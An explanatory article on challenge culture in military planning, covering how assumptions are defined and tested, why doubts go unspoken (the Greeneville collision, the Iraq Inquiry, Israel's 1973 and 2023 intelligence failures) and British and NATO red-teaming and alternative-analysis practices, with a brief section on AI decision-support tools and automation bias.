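# Challenge Culture and the Questioning of Assumptions in Military Decision-Making

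## What is an assumption in military planning, and what counts as challenging one?

Challenge culture in an armed force is the habits and rules that lead people to question the assumptions behind a plan before a commander commits to it. A planning assumption is a statement about the present or the future that planners treat as true without proof so that planning can continue. They need assumptions because they seldom know in advance what an enemy will do, whether an ally will open its airspace or how long a bridge will stand. Bad assumptions have done great harm. In *The Joker Is Wild*, Marshall (2011), a retired US brigadier general, recalls that the Schlieffen Plan, Germany's design for a quick victory over France in the First World War, rested on the assumptions that Britain would stay out of the war and that France would fall in six weeks. Both proved false. Marshall also cites the 2003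 invasion of Iraq, whose planners expected to find a welcoming population and weapons of mass destruction.

A commander has authority over a force and answers for what it does. The staff are the officers and specialists who gather information, draft plans and advise. An article in War on the Rocks, a US defence outlet, explains that armies have staffs because no one person can absorb all the intelligence, supply figures and reports on friendly units that bear on an operation; each section handles part of this information and turns it into something the commander can use. By the time a plan reaches the commander, other people have sifted the evidence for it, and a guess that the logistics section made on Monday can appear in Thursday's briefing as a date in a timetable. The commander still answers for the plan, since the US Army's manual on command, *ADP 6-0* (2019), says commanders can delegate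 authority but never responsibility.

### Fact, judgement and assumption

An assumption in military planning is a statement that planners treat as settled, although it isn't, so that they can continue planning. Suppose a force has to land by sea and move inland. The staff know some facts, such as that the harbour has two quays and that a survey team measured the depth of the channel last week. They may also have a judgement, which is a reasoned opinion on an open question. For example, a port engineer who has studied photographs of the damaged cranes thinks repairs will probably take two or three days, though a second engineer might disagree. The planners need a date to schedule the tanks and fuel, so they assume in the plan that the port will be usable by day three.

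The same sentence can be a judgement, an assumption or a fact, and its wording does not show which. "The port can unload ships on day three" is a judgement when an engineer says it, an assumption when a timetable relies on it, and a fact once a loaded ship has docked and unloaded there on day three. The doubt is lost when the judgement becomes an assumption. The engineer may think the chance is 70%, but planners must either schedule the ship or not, so the timetable shows only the date. Someone still has to take responsibility for the remaining 30% risk and prepare for it.

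NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Planning of Operations* (2026) requires an assumption to be logical, realistic and necessary for planning to continue. The assumption that the port will be usable is unnecessary if the force could land everything over a beach, and unrealistic if the cranes are lying in the harbour and nobody has a barge to lift them. NATO also forbids planners to assume away a critical problem, for instance by assuming that the enemy is less capable than it is or that their own side is more capable. Assumptions are also meant to be temporary. According to US joint doctrine, as quoted by Marshall, staffs should review their assumptions continually and try to resolve all of them before the order is issued, in this case by sending someone to inspect the port.

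*Facts and Assumptions at the Theater Strategic and Operational Levels of War*, a Small Wars Journal primer for planners, advises limiting assumptions to those "necessary and sufficient" for planning to continue. The more assumptions a plan depends on, the less likely it is that all of them will hold. If a plan depends on five independent assumptions, each 90% likely to hold, the chance that all five hold is about 59% (0.9⁵).

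Marshall complains that doctrine requires valid assumptions without providing a method for deciding which are valid. He proposes asking whether the plan would change if the assumption were dropped, what the risk is if it is wrong, and how sensitive the plan is to a small error in it. The last question matters most in the port case. A port that opens on day four is a nuisance if the force lands with ten days of fuel, but the same delay stops the tanks if it lands with three. In the second case, the staff need a branch plan, an alternative prepared in advance in case the assumption fails.

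All this presupposes that somebody has written the assumption down. Marshall gives the example of evacuating civilians from a foreign country. The commander's stated aim is that all citizens leave safely, and the plan has troops collecting them from designated points. The plan depends on the evacuees being able to reach those points, but nobody has said so. If they cannot, it is unclear whether the aim obliges the troops to go and fetch them. The word "usable" in the port sentence hides similar assumptions, such as that dockers will turn up for work and that the host government will let the ships in. A good part of challenging a plan is stating such assumptions explicitly so that the ordinary tests can be applied to them.

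### One plan, from task to order

In the first of NATO's seven planning steps, planning initiation, a higher headquarters sends down a task that comes with assumptions. US joint doctrine, as quoted by Marshall, tells subordinate commanders to treat these as true unless there is proof to the contrary, but to challenge any that look unrealistic. NATO's process gives commanders chances to do this. The commander's first guidance to the staff covers issues to clarify with the superior command, and a reconnaissance team may go ahead to the theatre, partly to confirm key assumptions. Time is short from the start. When headquarters plan one after another, NATO advises each to spend no more than a third of the available time reaching its commander's decision, leaving the rest for the units below.

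The second step is mission analysis, in which the staff work out what the task involves and write down their own assumptions. NATO's worked example of the reasoning also concerns a port. It starts from the fact that the existing seaports can handle only limited traffic. The staff deduce that the ports cannot receive large heavy forces quickly, and they conclude that specialist troops should go in early to enlarge them and that alternatives should be ready. Someone who doubts the conclusion can challenge any step, since the traffic figure may be out of date or the force may be lighter than the staff assumed. The commander personally takes part in the analysis, hears a briefing on it and validates the result, and is responsible for it from then on.

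Next, in steps three to five, the staff develop, analyse and compare courses of action, which are different ways of doing the job. They reject or repair any option that fails certain tests, including whether it is feasible with the time and resources likely to be available, whether its likely gains outweigh its drawbacks and whether it differs enough from the others. They then wargame the remaining options, ideally against both the enemy's most likely course of action and its most dangerous one. NATO warns that wargame results neither validate nor invalidate a course of action. Comparing the options also doesn't test what they have in common. If all three bring the tanks in through the same port on day three, the port won't account for any difference in their scores, so somebody has to raise it separately.

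At the sixth step, the staff brief the commander and recommend an option. The briefing includes an update on the assumptions they used, so it is the last scheduled chance to argue openly about day three. The commander may accept an option, change it, combine it with another or have the staff develop a new one, and should explain the choice, including the accepted risks.

The seventh step turns the choice into a detailed plan, from which orders follow, and assumptions can be lost from view in the process. Marine Corps University's *3-21 Assumptions*, a teaching page for US officers, tells planners to record their assumptions and, if possible, send them to higher headquarters, so that the commander there understands what risks a subordinate is accepting. But it includes assumptions only in operation plans and not in operation orders, on the ground that an assumption becomes a risk during execution.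 Issuing the order does not make an assumption any more certain. Marshall sees a danger in treating assumptions as a matter for planners only, since staffs may infer that they can stop managing them once the order is issued.

One remedy is to tie the assumption to a decision point, a moment when the staff expect the commander to have to choose. E-International Relations (2022) describes the decision support matrix, a table US forces use to match possible events with the decisions they would call for. An entry for the port might read, "If divers report the channel blocked on day two, switch to the beach." NATO also treats a significant change in the planning assumptions as grounds for restarting planning after the operation has begun.

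### Challenge, disobedience, refusal and complaint

Challenge means openly questioning a claim, an assumption or a plan before the decision is final. For example, a supply captain challenges an assumption by asking at the decision briefing how anyone knows the cranes will work by day three. The commander still makes the decision and may thank the captain but keep the planned date. The captain then loads the ships as ordered.

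If the captain instead holds back the fuel because day three still seems foolish, that is disobedience. Refusing an unlawful order is different again. Armed forces require their members to obey lawful orders, but a soldier who carries out a plainly criminal one, such as an order to fire on civilians to clear the dock, generally cannot use the order as a defence. The duty to refuse continues after the commander decides. Someone who challenges an assumption, by contrast, accuses nobody of breaking the law and may be raising an issue as minor as a crane. A complaint seeks redress for a wrong, usually one done to the person complaining, such as an unfair report or bullying by a superior. It goes through its own channel and can succeed or fail without changing the plan.

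Some institutions officially recognise challenge. The UK Ministry of Defence's *The good operation* (2018), a handbook for policy officials that draws on the official inquiry into the Iraq war, includes a ministry guide called *Reasonable Challenge*. Some also assign the job to a red team, which the ministry's *Red Teaming Handbook* (2021) defines as a team formed to rigorously analyse and challenge an organisation's plans and assumptions.

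Armed forces want candour before a decision and obedience after it, because questioning a plan becomes much more disruptive once the order is out. On the evening before, moving the landing to day five means a few more hours of work for the staff. After the order, thousands of people act on the same timetable without being able to consult one another, and an artillery commander who privately disbelieves the assumption about the port and keeps ammunition back can wreck the plan for units that trusted it. Candour matters beforehand because the person who knows about the cranes is probably not the person in charge, and people following orders will act on a bad assumption as efficiently as a good one. Commanders still want to hear after the decision that an assumption has failed, so a lieutenant who reports on day two that the channel is blocked is doing what the order requires.

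Mission command, in which a commander states the aim and leaves the method largely to subordinates, makes the two demands harder to separate. The US Army traces this approach to Helmuth von Moltke, the nineteenth-century chief of the Prussian general staff, who held that no plan of operations extends with any certainty beyond the first encounter with the enemy's main force. According to the Army's manual, no plan can cover every possibility and no one person can know enough to make every important decision, so subordinates should act on what they see, within the commander's intent, even when current orders no longer fit the situation. If the port is shut on day three, a battalion commander who knows the aim is to have fuel at a crossroads by day five can bring it over the beach without waiting for instructions.

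That freedom depends on obedience to the aim, since a subordinate who pursues some other aim is merely out of control. It also depends on candour, because the aim is only as good as the information behind it, and much of that information comes from subordinates. The Marine Corps practice of leaving assumptions out of orders is in tension with this need for candour. An officer who has seen only the order may not learn that day three was a guess, and so may be slow to recognise that the guess has failed.

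### Machine advice and three meanings of "confidence"

Commanders now get some of their advice from decision-support systems, software that supplies information, predictions or recommendations that a person may accept or reject. One example is Agent Network, which the Pentagon launched in June 2026. According to War on the Rocks, it continuously scans intelligence and operational systems and gives commanders options within seconds, while people still select the targets. E-International Relations points out that a decision is the output of a process, so software used early in that process affects the result even when a person makes the final choice.

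People may rely on such advice more than its accuracy warrants (automation bias) or reject it when it is probably right (algorithm aversion). To tell which has happened, we have to separate three things that people call "confidence". One is stated confidence, the certainty a source expresses, such as a forecasting program's 95% chance that the port will be usable by day three or an engineer's "almost certainly". Stated confidence may be unreliable. The *Red Teaming Handbook* lists among the Iraq inquiry's findings that officials had presented the intelligence on Iraqi weapons with "misleading and unjustified certainty".

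Tested reliability is how often the source has been right in trials or past use under comparable conditions. If the program has made a hundred forecasts with 95% confidence that a port would open on time, and the port did so in 60 cases, its tested reliability is 60%. Trial conditions may differ from those in which a system will be used. War on the Rocks reports that in a 2025 trial at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada, an AI system drew up courses of action in under a minute and scored 97% for viability, which roughly means that the plans could work given limits such as fuel and available forces. Human planners took about 19 minutes and scored 48%. But the vendor had cleaned and organised the data beforehand, so the score is much weaker evidence of how the system would perform in a headquarters at war than of how it performs on prepared data. One operator called the output an "80 percent solution",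 meaning a useful start that experienced planners still had to finish. Neither the 97% nor the 80% was the system's own estimate of whether it was right.

The third meaning is how sure the listener feels. A commander may leave the briefing certain about day three because the program has been right before, which is a fair reason, or merely because the map looked good and the briefing officer spoke without hesitation.

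## Why do doubts go unspoken or unheard in a military hierarchy?

For a doubt to change a plan, somebody must notice the weak assumption, say so, and persuade a person with authority to act. A hierarchy can fail at any of these steps, and each failure needs a different remedy. Encouraging staff to speak up does little good if nobody has noticed the problem or if the commander has stopped listening. In real cases, it can be hard to tell which step failed, because the people involved often disagree afterwards about what they saw and whom they told.

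### When nobody notices the assumption

An assumption is hardest to notice when everyone in the room shares it. Short postings make this worse. Officers in many armed forces change jobs every two or three years, so the only one who remembers that a timing in the plan was a guess may have left before anyone uses the plan. The successor has a few months to learn the job before thinking about the next one.

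The Iraq Inquiry, the official British investigation that reported in 2016, found that before the 2003 invasion ministers and intelligence staff held an "ingrained belief" that Saddam Hussein's regime had kept chemical and biological weapons and was successfully hiding them. Neither policy officials nor the Joint Intelligence Committee, which assesses intelligence for ministers, ever examined the possibility that Iraq no longer had any.

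The belief that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction survived because the people who held it could explain away the evidence against it. When inspectors found little, ministers stressed how good Iraq was at deceiving inspectors. When Iraq denied having the weapons, the government accused it of lying. Suppose an official is 95% sure that the weapons exist and thinks that inspectors would miss them nine times out of ten. If the inspectors find nothing, the official should still be about 94% sure. That calculation is sound, but the official made a mistake in never asking what justified the 95% or the nine out of ten.

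The same information could support another view. Robin Cook, a minister who resigned on the eve of the war, argued that Iraq probably had no weapons of mass destruction in the usual sense of a device that could hit a distant city. But even he thought it probably had biological toxins and battlefield chemical munitions.

Weak assumptions also went unchallenged because papers had limited circulation, and officials can't question a paper they don't know exists. The Iraq Inquiry found that departments kept important analysis to themselves, and that a series of Ministry of Defence papers on military strategy did not routinely reach everyone with a direct interest in them. It concluded that, in the planning as a whole, people seldom challenged untested assumptions and that, when they did, "the issue was not always followed through".

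### Groupthink and its critics

In 2004 the US Senate's intelligence committee blamed the American version of this error partly on groupthink, a group's tendency to drift towards agreement instead of testing its reasoning. The psychologist Irving Janis made the term famous in *Victims of Groupthink* (1972). He compared American decisions that had gone badly, including the failed landing of Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs in 1961 and the escalation of the Vietnam War, with two that he thought were made well, the Marshall Plan and the handling of the Cuban missile crisis.

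Janis traces the problem to close-knit groups that work under stress, cut off from outside advice, with a leader who has already made a preference known. Members value their place in the group, so they keep their doubts to themselves. Each then takes the others' silence for agreement, which makes the next doubt harder to voice. Members press anyone who does object to drop the objection, and some, unasked, keep unwelcome information from the leader. As a result, the group considers few options and prepares for few setbacks. Before the Bay of Pigs landing, for example, the historian Arthur Schlesinger, then an adviser to President Kennedy, opposed the plan in a memorandum but said little in the meetings, and later regretted not saying more.

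Janis picked these cases knowing how they had ended, which weakens them as evidence. Historians looking for faults seldom study groups that agreed quickly and then succeeded, so we cannot tell from these cases whether close-knit groups decide worse than others. Roderick Kramer (1998) re-examined the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam using records that had since become public, and argued that political calculation explained the presidents' choices better than a wish for harmony. Philip Tetlock and colleagues (1992) had raters score historical accounts of decision-making groups on a standard set of descriptions. Groups with faulty structures and procedures showed more of the symptoms Janis had listed, but cohesion made no clear difference.

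An early laboratory experiment produced a similar result. Flowers (1977) gave student teams a problem to solve and trained their leaders either to encourage discussion or to push their own solution from the start. Teams with open leaders proposed more solutions and used more of the available facts, and the team's cohesion made no significant difference. The students had no careers at stake, so the result may understate the effect in a headquarters. The finding on cohesion is encouraging for armed forces, which depend on it, because a commander can withhold an opinion for half an hour without weakening the team's cohesion.

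Commanders can discourage doubts by stating a preference early. If a commander remarks during mission analysis that the port looks like the best option, an officer who would have mentioned the cranes simply as information now has to contradict the commander to do so. The staff also spend the next two days making the port option work, so by the decision briefing they have more material in favour of the port than of the beach. The commander sees a strong case for the port and may not realise that the earlier remark helped to produce it.

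### When someone notices and stays silent

The authority gradient is the difference in rank or standing between two people, which affects how readily the junior one speaks up. In an armed force, the superior who hears an objection often also writes the appraisal on which the junior's promotion depends. Suppose a supply captain thinks there is a 30% chance that a port will open late, and a 20% chance that raising this would change the plan. Speaking up then has only a 6% chance of averting a delay (0.3 × 0.2). The whole force would share that benefit, but the captain alone would bear the consequences of irritating a colonel in a hurried briefing. A captain who is due to change jobs next month has even less reason to speak up. Staying silent can therefore be sensible for the captain even when the force would gain a great deal from the question.

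On 9 February 2001, the US submarine Greeneville, surfacing at speed off Hawaii, struck and sank the Ehime Maru, a Japanese fishing and training ship, killing nine people. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Marine Accident Brief* attributes the collision largely to poor communication among the people responsible for tracking other ships.

The submarine was running late and carrying 16 civilian guests. A control room screen that repeated the sonar data was broken, and guests stood in front of other displays. The captain had in effect taken over from the officer of the deck, who normally directs the submarine's movements, and was giving that officer orders to repeat. He then told the officer to get ready for periscope depth within five minutes, although his own standing orders required at least eight.

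The haste mattered because a submarine's crew work out a ship's distance from how the ship's bearing changes as the submarine moves, which requires holding at least two steady courses for about three minutes each. Greeneville held a steady heading and speed for less than 25 seconds on one of its two courses. The NTSB calculated that holding both courses for the full time would have changed the Ehime Maru's bearing by about 50 degrees, instead of about 10, and alerted the crew that it was close.

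The officer of the deck had qualified about six months earlier, and the submarine had spent four of those months in a shipyard. He thought the five-minute order was unusual and worried about the time limit, but he skipped the briefing at which the operators would have pooled what they knew about nearby ships. He said later that he would normally never have skipped it, but the captain, the second-in-command and an admiral's chief of staff were all present, and he trusted the captain to judge the situation faster than he could. He never told the captain that he couldn't determine whether the submarine needed more time to track the ships around it.

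The fire control technician, a 14-year veteran, calculated the positions of those ships, and his silence is harder to interpret. The captain announced that he had "a good feel" for the contacts. About two minutes later, the technician's updated estimate put the Ehime Maru 4,000 yards away and approaching, when the true distance was about 2,500. Standing orders required him to report any ship at 4,000 yards or less, and he did not. He told investigators that he had failed to notice the range because he was rushing to finish. But the NTSB also describes him as discounting the estimate and as reluctant to interrupt a captain who was busy with guests.

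He also said that he moved his estimate out to 9,000 yards because the captain had looked through the periscope and reported nothing close. The recorded data suggest that he made this change only after the collision. Either way, by his own account he gave the captain's brief look more weight than a calculation that fitted the sonar data well.

Even a well-liked superior can discourage contradiction simply by sounding sure. Fear explains little of the crew's silence, because the captain was popular and his officers were willing to remind him of things. The navigator and the second-in-command both told him that the submarine was due back at two o'clock. But every crew member whom the Navy or the NTSB interviewed claimed never to have doubted his assessment. The investigators suspected that respect was the problem, because the crew seemed to assume that if the captain thought the surface was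 clear, it was.

### Psychological safety and false reports

Psychological safety is the belief that one can be candid and raise problems without fear of reprisal. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Psychological safety in MOD major projects* (2022) examined it in the programmes that buy and develop British military equipment, using interviews with the leaders of 12 major projects and 244 survey responses from team members. The study found more psychological safety than fear. About 83% of respondents disagreed that it was difficult to ask teammates for help, although people felt least comfortable taking risks.

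The behaviour of team and project leaders had the strongest influence on psychological safety. Together with clear direction, it accounted for about half of the variation in safety scores. Wider research usually finds that a team's learning habits matter most, but the researchers suggest that leaders may matter more in defence because it is so hierarchical. Teams that often tested their assumptions tended to report more psychological safety and better performance.

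The project leaders felt less safe than might be expected from their teams. They complained of "the absence of a challenge culture" above them, and of budget cuts made without considering what projects could then no longer deliver. Some apparently kept their teams open by not passing on pressure from above. A survey of small teams could therefore show good results even if bad news still stopped one level above them.

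Psychological safety also accounted for 37.5% of the variation in team performance scores. But the same staff rated both their psychological safety and their own teams' performance, so a cheerful respondent would give higher scores on both. The survey therefore cannot show that safety improves performance. Its findings also may not apply to a headquarters planning an attack, where staff work under more pressure than in a procurement office.

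People can also hide a doubt by signing a form. For *Lying to Ourselves* (2015), Leonard Wong and Stephen Gerras, both retired officers at the US Army War College, held discussions with officers from captain to colonel and with civilians on the Army staff. They found that false reporting had become routine because the Army demanded more than units had time to do. Wong had earlier counted 297 days of required training for company commanders, who had only 256 days to complete it. Since no unit could comply, and superiors wanted to hear that it had, officers certified training that had been only partly done or not done at all.

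Many of these officers did not think of themselves as lying. They spoke of "checking the box" or giving headquarters what it wanted. Wong and Gerras call this process ethical fading, in which people lose sight of the moral side of a decision. Their study drew on conversations rather than a random sample, so it cannot be used to estimate how often officers falsify reports, but it explains how false information can enter a plan without any conspiracy. A staff officer who reads that every company has finished its training treats this as a fact and has no reason to list it as an assumption.

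Officers also learn the risks of candour by watching what happens to their seniors. In February 2025 President Trump removed General Charles Q. Brown, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the most senior officer in the US forces. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announced at the same time that he was replacing the head of the Navy, the deputy head of the Air Force and the services' top uniformed lawyers. Hegseth said the new leadership would focus the forces on deterring, fighting and winning wars, and that he did not want lawyers to be roadblocks to orders. In September he told an assembly of generals and admirals that it was almost impossible to change a culture with the people who had helped create it.

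The case most relevant to candour came in August 2025, when Hegseth dismissed Lieutenant General Jeffrey Kruse, the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency. The agency had produced an early assessment that American air strikes had set back Iran's nuclear programme by only a few months, which the president had publicly rejected. Officials cited a loss of confidence in Kruse. A president is entitled to choose military advisers, and the Pentagon did not say that it had punished anyone for voicing a doubt. But an analyst who sees a dismissal follow an unwelcome assessment may conclude that candour is risky, whatever the real reason was. Surveys or assessments from before and after would be needed to tell whether officers actually became quieter.

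### When someone speaks and is dismissed

Even when someone at the bottom of a hierarchy voices a doubt, it may not reach the top. If a warning has to pass through four levels, and each passes it on intact with probability 0.8, it reaches the top only 41% of the time (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41). Removing one level raises the figure to 51%. For the warning to get through 80% of the time, each of the four levels would have to pass it on about 95% of the time. A second, independent chain of four levels would raise the chance that at least one copy arrives to about 65%.

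These figures hold only if each level decides independently. In practice, officers at different levels often share the same view of the enemy. A warning that convinces one of them will then probably convince the rest, but one that fails will also fail when someone repeats it. Sending it through a second channel helps much less if the people there share that view.

Levels of command can also weaken a warning as they pass it up. For example, a lieutenant might report that the enemy is preparing to attack. The battalion changes this to "may be preparing", the brigade reports unusual activity that could be an exercise, and the division tells its superiors that the exercise continues. Each officer can defend the change because most alarms are false, and nobody wants a reputation for raising false alarms. If the lieutenant put the chance of an attack at 60% and each of four levels reduced that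 estimate by a fifth, the commander at the top would receive an estimate of about 25%.

The Iraq Inquiry praised the "can do" attitude of British forces in the years after the invasion but warned that it could keep the truth about conditions on the ground from reaching senior people. On several occasions the prime minister, the foreign secretary and the head of the Army visited Iraq and found conditions much worse than reports had led them to expect.

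Before the invasion of Iraq, warnings about the aftermath reached the top of government without being softened, but had little effect. British policy was based on the assumption that the United States would lead the post-war effort well, that the United Nations would soon take over the administration and that reconstruction would proceed in safety. Tony Blair, the prime minister, had received warnings for months that this was too optimistic. The British ambassador in Washington wrote in September 2002 that Iraq would probably make pacifying Afghanistan "look like child's play". In March 2003 Ministry of Defence officials, the general in charge of joint operations and the Treasury each raised the need to prepare for the worst case. The inquiry found no evidence that any person or department took responsibility for these preparations, and no one made them.

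The results soon appeared in Basra, where British commanders had to improvise when looting broke out. Intelligence staff had predicted lawlessness, but the order authorising the operation did not tell troops how to deal with it. Blair later said that nobody could have known how hard the aftermath would be. The Iraq Inquiry rejected this and held that he had not needed hindsight to reach the conclusions he later drew. Nobody had made a named person answerable for each warning, although the people who gave the warnings had not been silenced.

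### Israel in 1973 and 2023

In October 1973 Egypt and Syria surprised Israel with a joint attack. Israeli military intelligence had believed that Egypt would not go to war until it could strike deep inside Israel, and that Syria would not go to war without Egypt. In the week before the attack, Lieutenant Binyamin Siman-Tov, an intelligence officer in Israel's Southern Command, wrote two papers arguing that an Egyptian exercise beside the Suez Canal might be cover for a real crossing. His superior left the argument out of the command's reports. After the war, military intelligence set up a devil's-advocate unit, known as Ipcha Mistabra (Aramaic for "the opposite is more likely"), to argue against its own assessments.

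On 7 October 2023, Hamas attacked from Gaza, killing about 1,200 people and taking 251 hostages. Israeli intelligence had held a version of Hamas's invasion plan, which it called Jericho Wall, since 2018 and a more detailed version since May 2022. According to Ynetnews' *'Jericho Wall'*, most of the senior officers who discussed the plan thought it described a force Hamas hoped to build, not an operation it was about to launch. Herzi Halevi became chief of staff in January 2023, and nobody briefed him on the plan when he first visited Southern Command in that post. He has said he learned of it only after the war began. Rapid turnover cannot fully explain this gap, since he had earlier headed both military intelligence and Southern Command.

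Junior soldiers did raise the alarm. Lawfare, a US site on law and security, reports that a young non-commissioned officer wrote three warnings in six months about Hamas exercises that simulated raids on Israeli communities and military targets. Women who watched the border on surveillance screens reported practice attacks on tanks and efforts to disable cameras. The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a US research centre, quotes an email from an analyst in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, who insisted that Hamas's plan was no longer "only on paper". A lieutenant colonel replied to the analyst's warnings, "It sounds imaginary to me."

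The army discharged the Gaza Division's intelligence officer in September 2026. *IDF dismisses Gaza Division intelligence officer over October 7 failures* (Swan, 2026) reports an allegation that he had called the analyst's warnings "completely imaginary". The officer disputes the army's account. In court papers described in *Gaza intelligence officer's explosive defense revealed* (Israel National News, 2026), he says he ordered the search for Hamas exercises that led to the analyst's discovery, wrote to her hoping to develop the assessment further, and called a discussion to challenge the division's assumptions about a large raid.

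By his own account, the officer did not invite the analyst to the meeting, although it was held to question the accepted view and she had already questioned it. He scheduled it for after the autumn holidays. The division's commander heard about the new intelligence only later. The officer also argues that warning of war was not the division's job, while the army says his post included it. The court upheld his dismissal. He could sincerely believe he was encouraging challenge while she had good reason to think nobody was listening.

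On the night before the 7 October attack, senior officers discussed signs of unusual activity, but secrecy again limited who took part, this time to protect intelligence sources. Ynetnews' *Despite IDF warning of rocket strike, Nova party not shut down* reports that the head of military intelligence and the commander of the air force were not included. The officers considered three explanations: a drill, preparation against an Israeli attack, and preparation for an attack by Hamas within hours. The army's report of February 2025, as summarised in the BBC's *Israel's military failed to protect civilians, first report on 7 October attack*, accepts that the wish to protect sources contributed to the failure to raise the alert. Restricting the discussion also excluded people who might have thought a Hamas attack was the likely explanation. Raising the alert could have exposed the sources, so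 the officers had a reason to prefer the explanations that required no action.

According to Ynetnews, the army's investigators first concluded that, unlike in 1973, nobody had identified signs of an approaching war. In November 2025 an expert panel under the retired general Sami Turgeman, which reviewed 25 of the army's inquiries and interviewed 80 officials, put more weight on what the army had already known. The panel wrote that army units had "high-quality and exceptional intelligence", as quoted in TRT World's *Israel's army chief calls for 'systemic' probe into October 7 'failures'*. The two accounts are compatible if the people who held the information did not recognise it as a warning. Israel National News lists the panel's six main causes, which include the failure to deal with Jericho Wall and a flawed organisational culture.

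Analysts disagree about the underlying cause. Milshtein (2026), in *50 years and one day*, names groupthink among the patterns that returned from 1973, alongside contempt for the enemy and overconfidence in technology. Stein (2024) gives more importance to worldviews and the political priorities that follow from them, and places individual psychology and organisational faults within that context. Stein's account fits the evidence better than Janis's picture of a small, close-knit group, because officers who had never met could make the same mistake. The Jerusalem Post reports that military, security service and political leaders had all failed to consider a mass invasion, and that officials dismissed or reinterpreted anything that contradicted the belief that Hamas was deterred.

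Hindsight makes all these warnings look clearer than they were. Commanders receive many alarms, and acting on each one is expensive. In the spring of 1973 Israel raised its readiness for a war that did not come. The head of military intelligence, who had thought war unlikely, gained credibility, but in October his reassurance was wrong. Still, a commander who decides not to mobilise can send a patrol, ask for another source or hear the analyst in person. It is fair to criticise the officers in 2023 for doing too few of these simple checks.

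The IDF's devil's-advocate unit was supposed to make sure that somebody questioned the accepted view. According to a Channel 12 report relayed in The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*, the unit's head challenged that view four times in the weeks before Hamas's attack of 7 October 2023. He did so twice in intelligence meetings and twice in papers, dated 21 and 26 September, which he says went to decision-makers across the army and the government. He argued that Hamas would soon start a confrontation because Israel was moving closer to Saudi Arabia and the rival Palestinian Authority was recovering. The report rests on a letter he wrote in December, after the attack. He had apparently predicted a confrontation without specifying a mass invasion.

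If the letter is accurate, the unit did its job and the warning still changed little. The role itself may be part of the reason. Readers expect a devil's advocate to disagree, so they learn little when one does. If a unit would write a dissenting paper in a quiet September as well as in a dangerous one, its dissent does not help a commander tell the two apart unless the paper contains new evidence or a test that someone can carry out. Experiments on devil's advocacy have therefore compared people told to argue against a plan with people who believe it is wrong.

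## How do armed forces train staff to question assumptions?

After the 1973 war, Israel assigned a specialist unit to question assumptions. Britain told all its officials and officers to do so after the Iraq war. The US Army trained specialists for about 17 years and then closed their school. These programmes overlap a good deal in what they teach, because NATO adapted its version largely from an earlier British guide and took most of its techniques from intelligence analysis and business.

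### Britain after Iraq and the Nimrod

The UK Ministry of Defence wants policy officials to read *The good operation* when they take up a post and consult it again during an operation. The ministry published the handbook on 18 January 2018 and lists no later update. It follows the Chilcot Checklist, ten questions that the Cabinet Office drew from Sir John Chilcot's Iraq Inquiry. The questions range from why Britain should care about a crisis to whether the policy is working. Under analysis, officials have to say whether anyone has exposed their assumptions to analytical tools or external challenge, and under planning, who is accountable for what. The handbook's warning signs include a timetable set by politics instead of by events, and a situation in which "something is obviously wrong, but no-one is questioning it".

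*Reasonable Challenge*, the one-page guide at the back, has separate advice for people who make a challenge and people who receive one. Challengers should be polite, explain their reasoning with evidence and speak while there is still time to change course. The ministry calls this a duty, but also expects them to accept the decision if it stays the same. It reserves the whistleblowing process for breaches of regularity or propriety.

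The guide suggests that a private conversation or a small meeting may suit a challenge better than a large meeting where people are already taking positions. A supply captain with doubts about a port, for example, would raise them with the logistics colonel alone. That spares the colonel embarrassment and probably gets the captain a better hearing, but other officers who privately share the doubts never hear them raised.

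British military aviation had already taken up the questioning of assumptions after a fatal accident. On 2 September 2006 an RAF Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan minutes after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people aboard died. The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry, the Nimrod Review (2009). He severely criticised the aircraft's safety case, the document that should have shown it was safe to fly. The people who compiled it had treated the work as a paper exercise because they assumed that the Nimrod was safe after some thirty years of successful flying.

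A clean record is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. Suppose a fleet has refuelled in the air 1,000 times without a fire. If the true risk of fire were 0.3% per refuelling, the fleet would still have about a 5% chance of such a record (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so the record cannot rule out a risk that most crews would find alarming.

Haddon-Cave took four features of a good safety culture from the psychologist James Reason: people report mistakes, superiors treat them fairly, and the organisation adapts and learns. He added a questioning culture, in which people at every level keep asking "why?" and "what if?". This goes further than a right to object in meetings. The engineers who worked on the safety case needed to question an old belief that made the form they were completing seem unimportant, rather than contradict an overbearing general.

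### From red teams to a habit

The second edition of the UK Ministry of Defence's *Red Teaming Handbook*, published in 2013, dealt with independent red teams. The third, published in June 2021, is mainly about what the ministry calls a red team mindset, in which ordinary staff apply quick checks to their everyday work. It still covers formal teams, with a separate set of slower techniques that can take several hours. The third edition is still current, and the government was promoting it in a notice in April 2026.

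The ministry's reason was that a separate team takes time to form, and overstretched headquarters often can't spare the people. The ministry recommends a team of about six, including both subject experts and intelligent outsiders. Planners may resent the team, or a sponsor may use it selectively to do a "hatchet job" on a plan. The ministry concedes, though, that outsiders have no stake in the plan and can look at it afresh. A planner with a red team mindset still has the same boss and deadline, and has usually helped to write the plan.

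NATO calls its method of questioning assumptions alternative analysis. The second edition of its *Alternative Analysis Handbook* (NATO, 2017) defines this as deliberately applying independent, critical thought and alternative perspectives to improve decisions. NATO Allied Command Transformation still offers the handbook and a training course on its *Alternative Analysis* web page. The handbook has more than twenty techniques, many as familiar as brainstorming, and any staff officer can learn them without training in analysis. A commander can order a session, the officer who owns the problem can request one, or a trained facilitator can suggest it.

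Some techniques address a problem specific to alliances. NATO observes that fluent English speakers tend to dominate its meetings, while colleagues who need longer to put a thought into English stay silent, even though they may have something to say. It therefore has participants write their ideas down before anyone talks, or speak in turn around the table.

Other courses teach similar habits under different names. The CIMIC-COE's *NATO CIMIC Analysis and Assessment Course*, for example, invites applicants to challenge their assumptions. It runs for two weeks in The Hague and is for staff who deal with civilian matters in military operations.

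### The school at Fort Leavenworth

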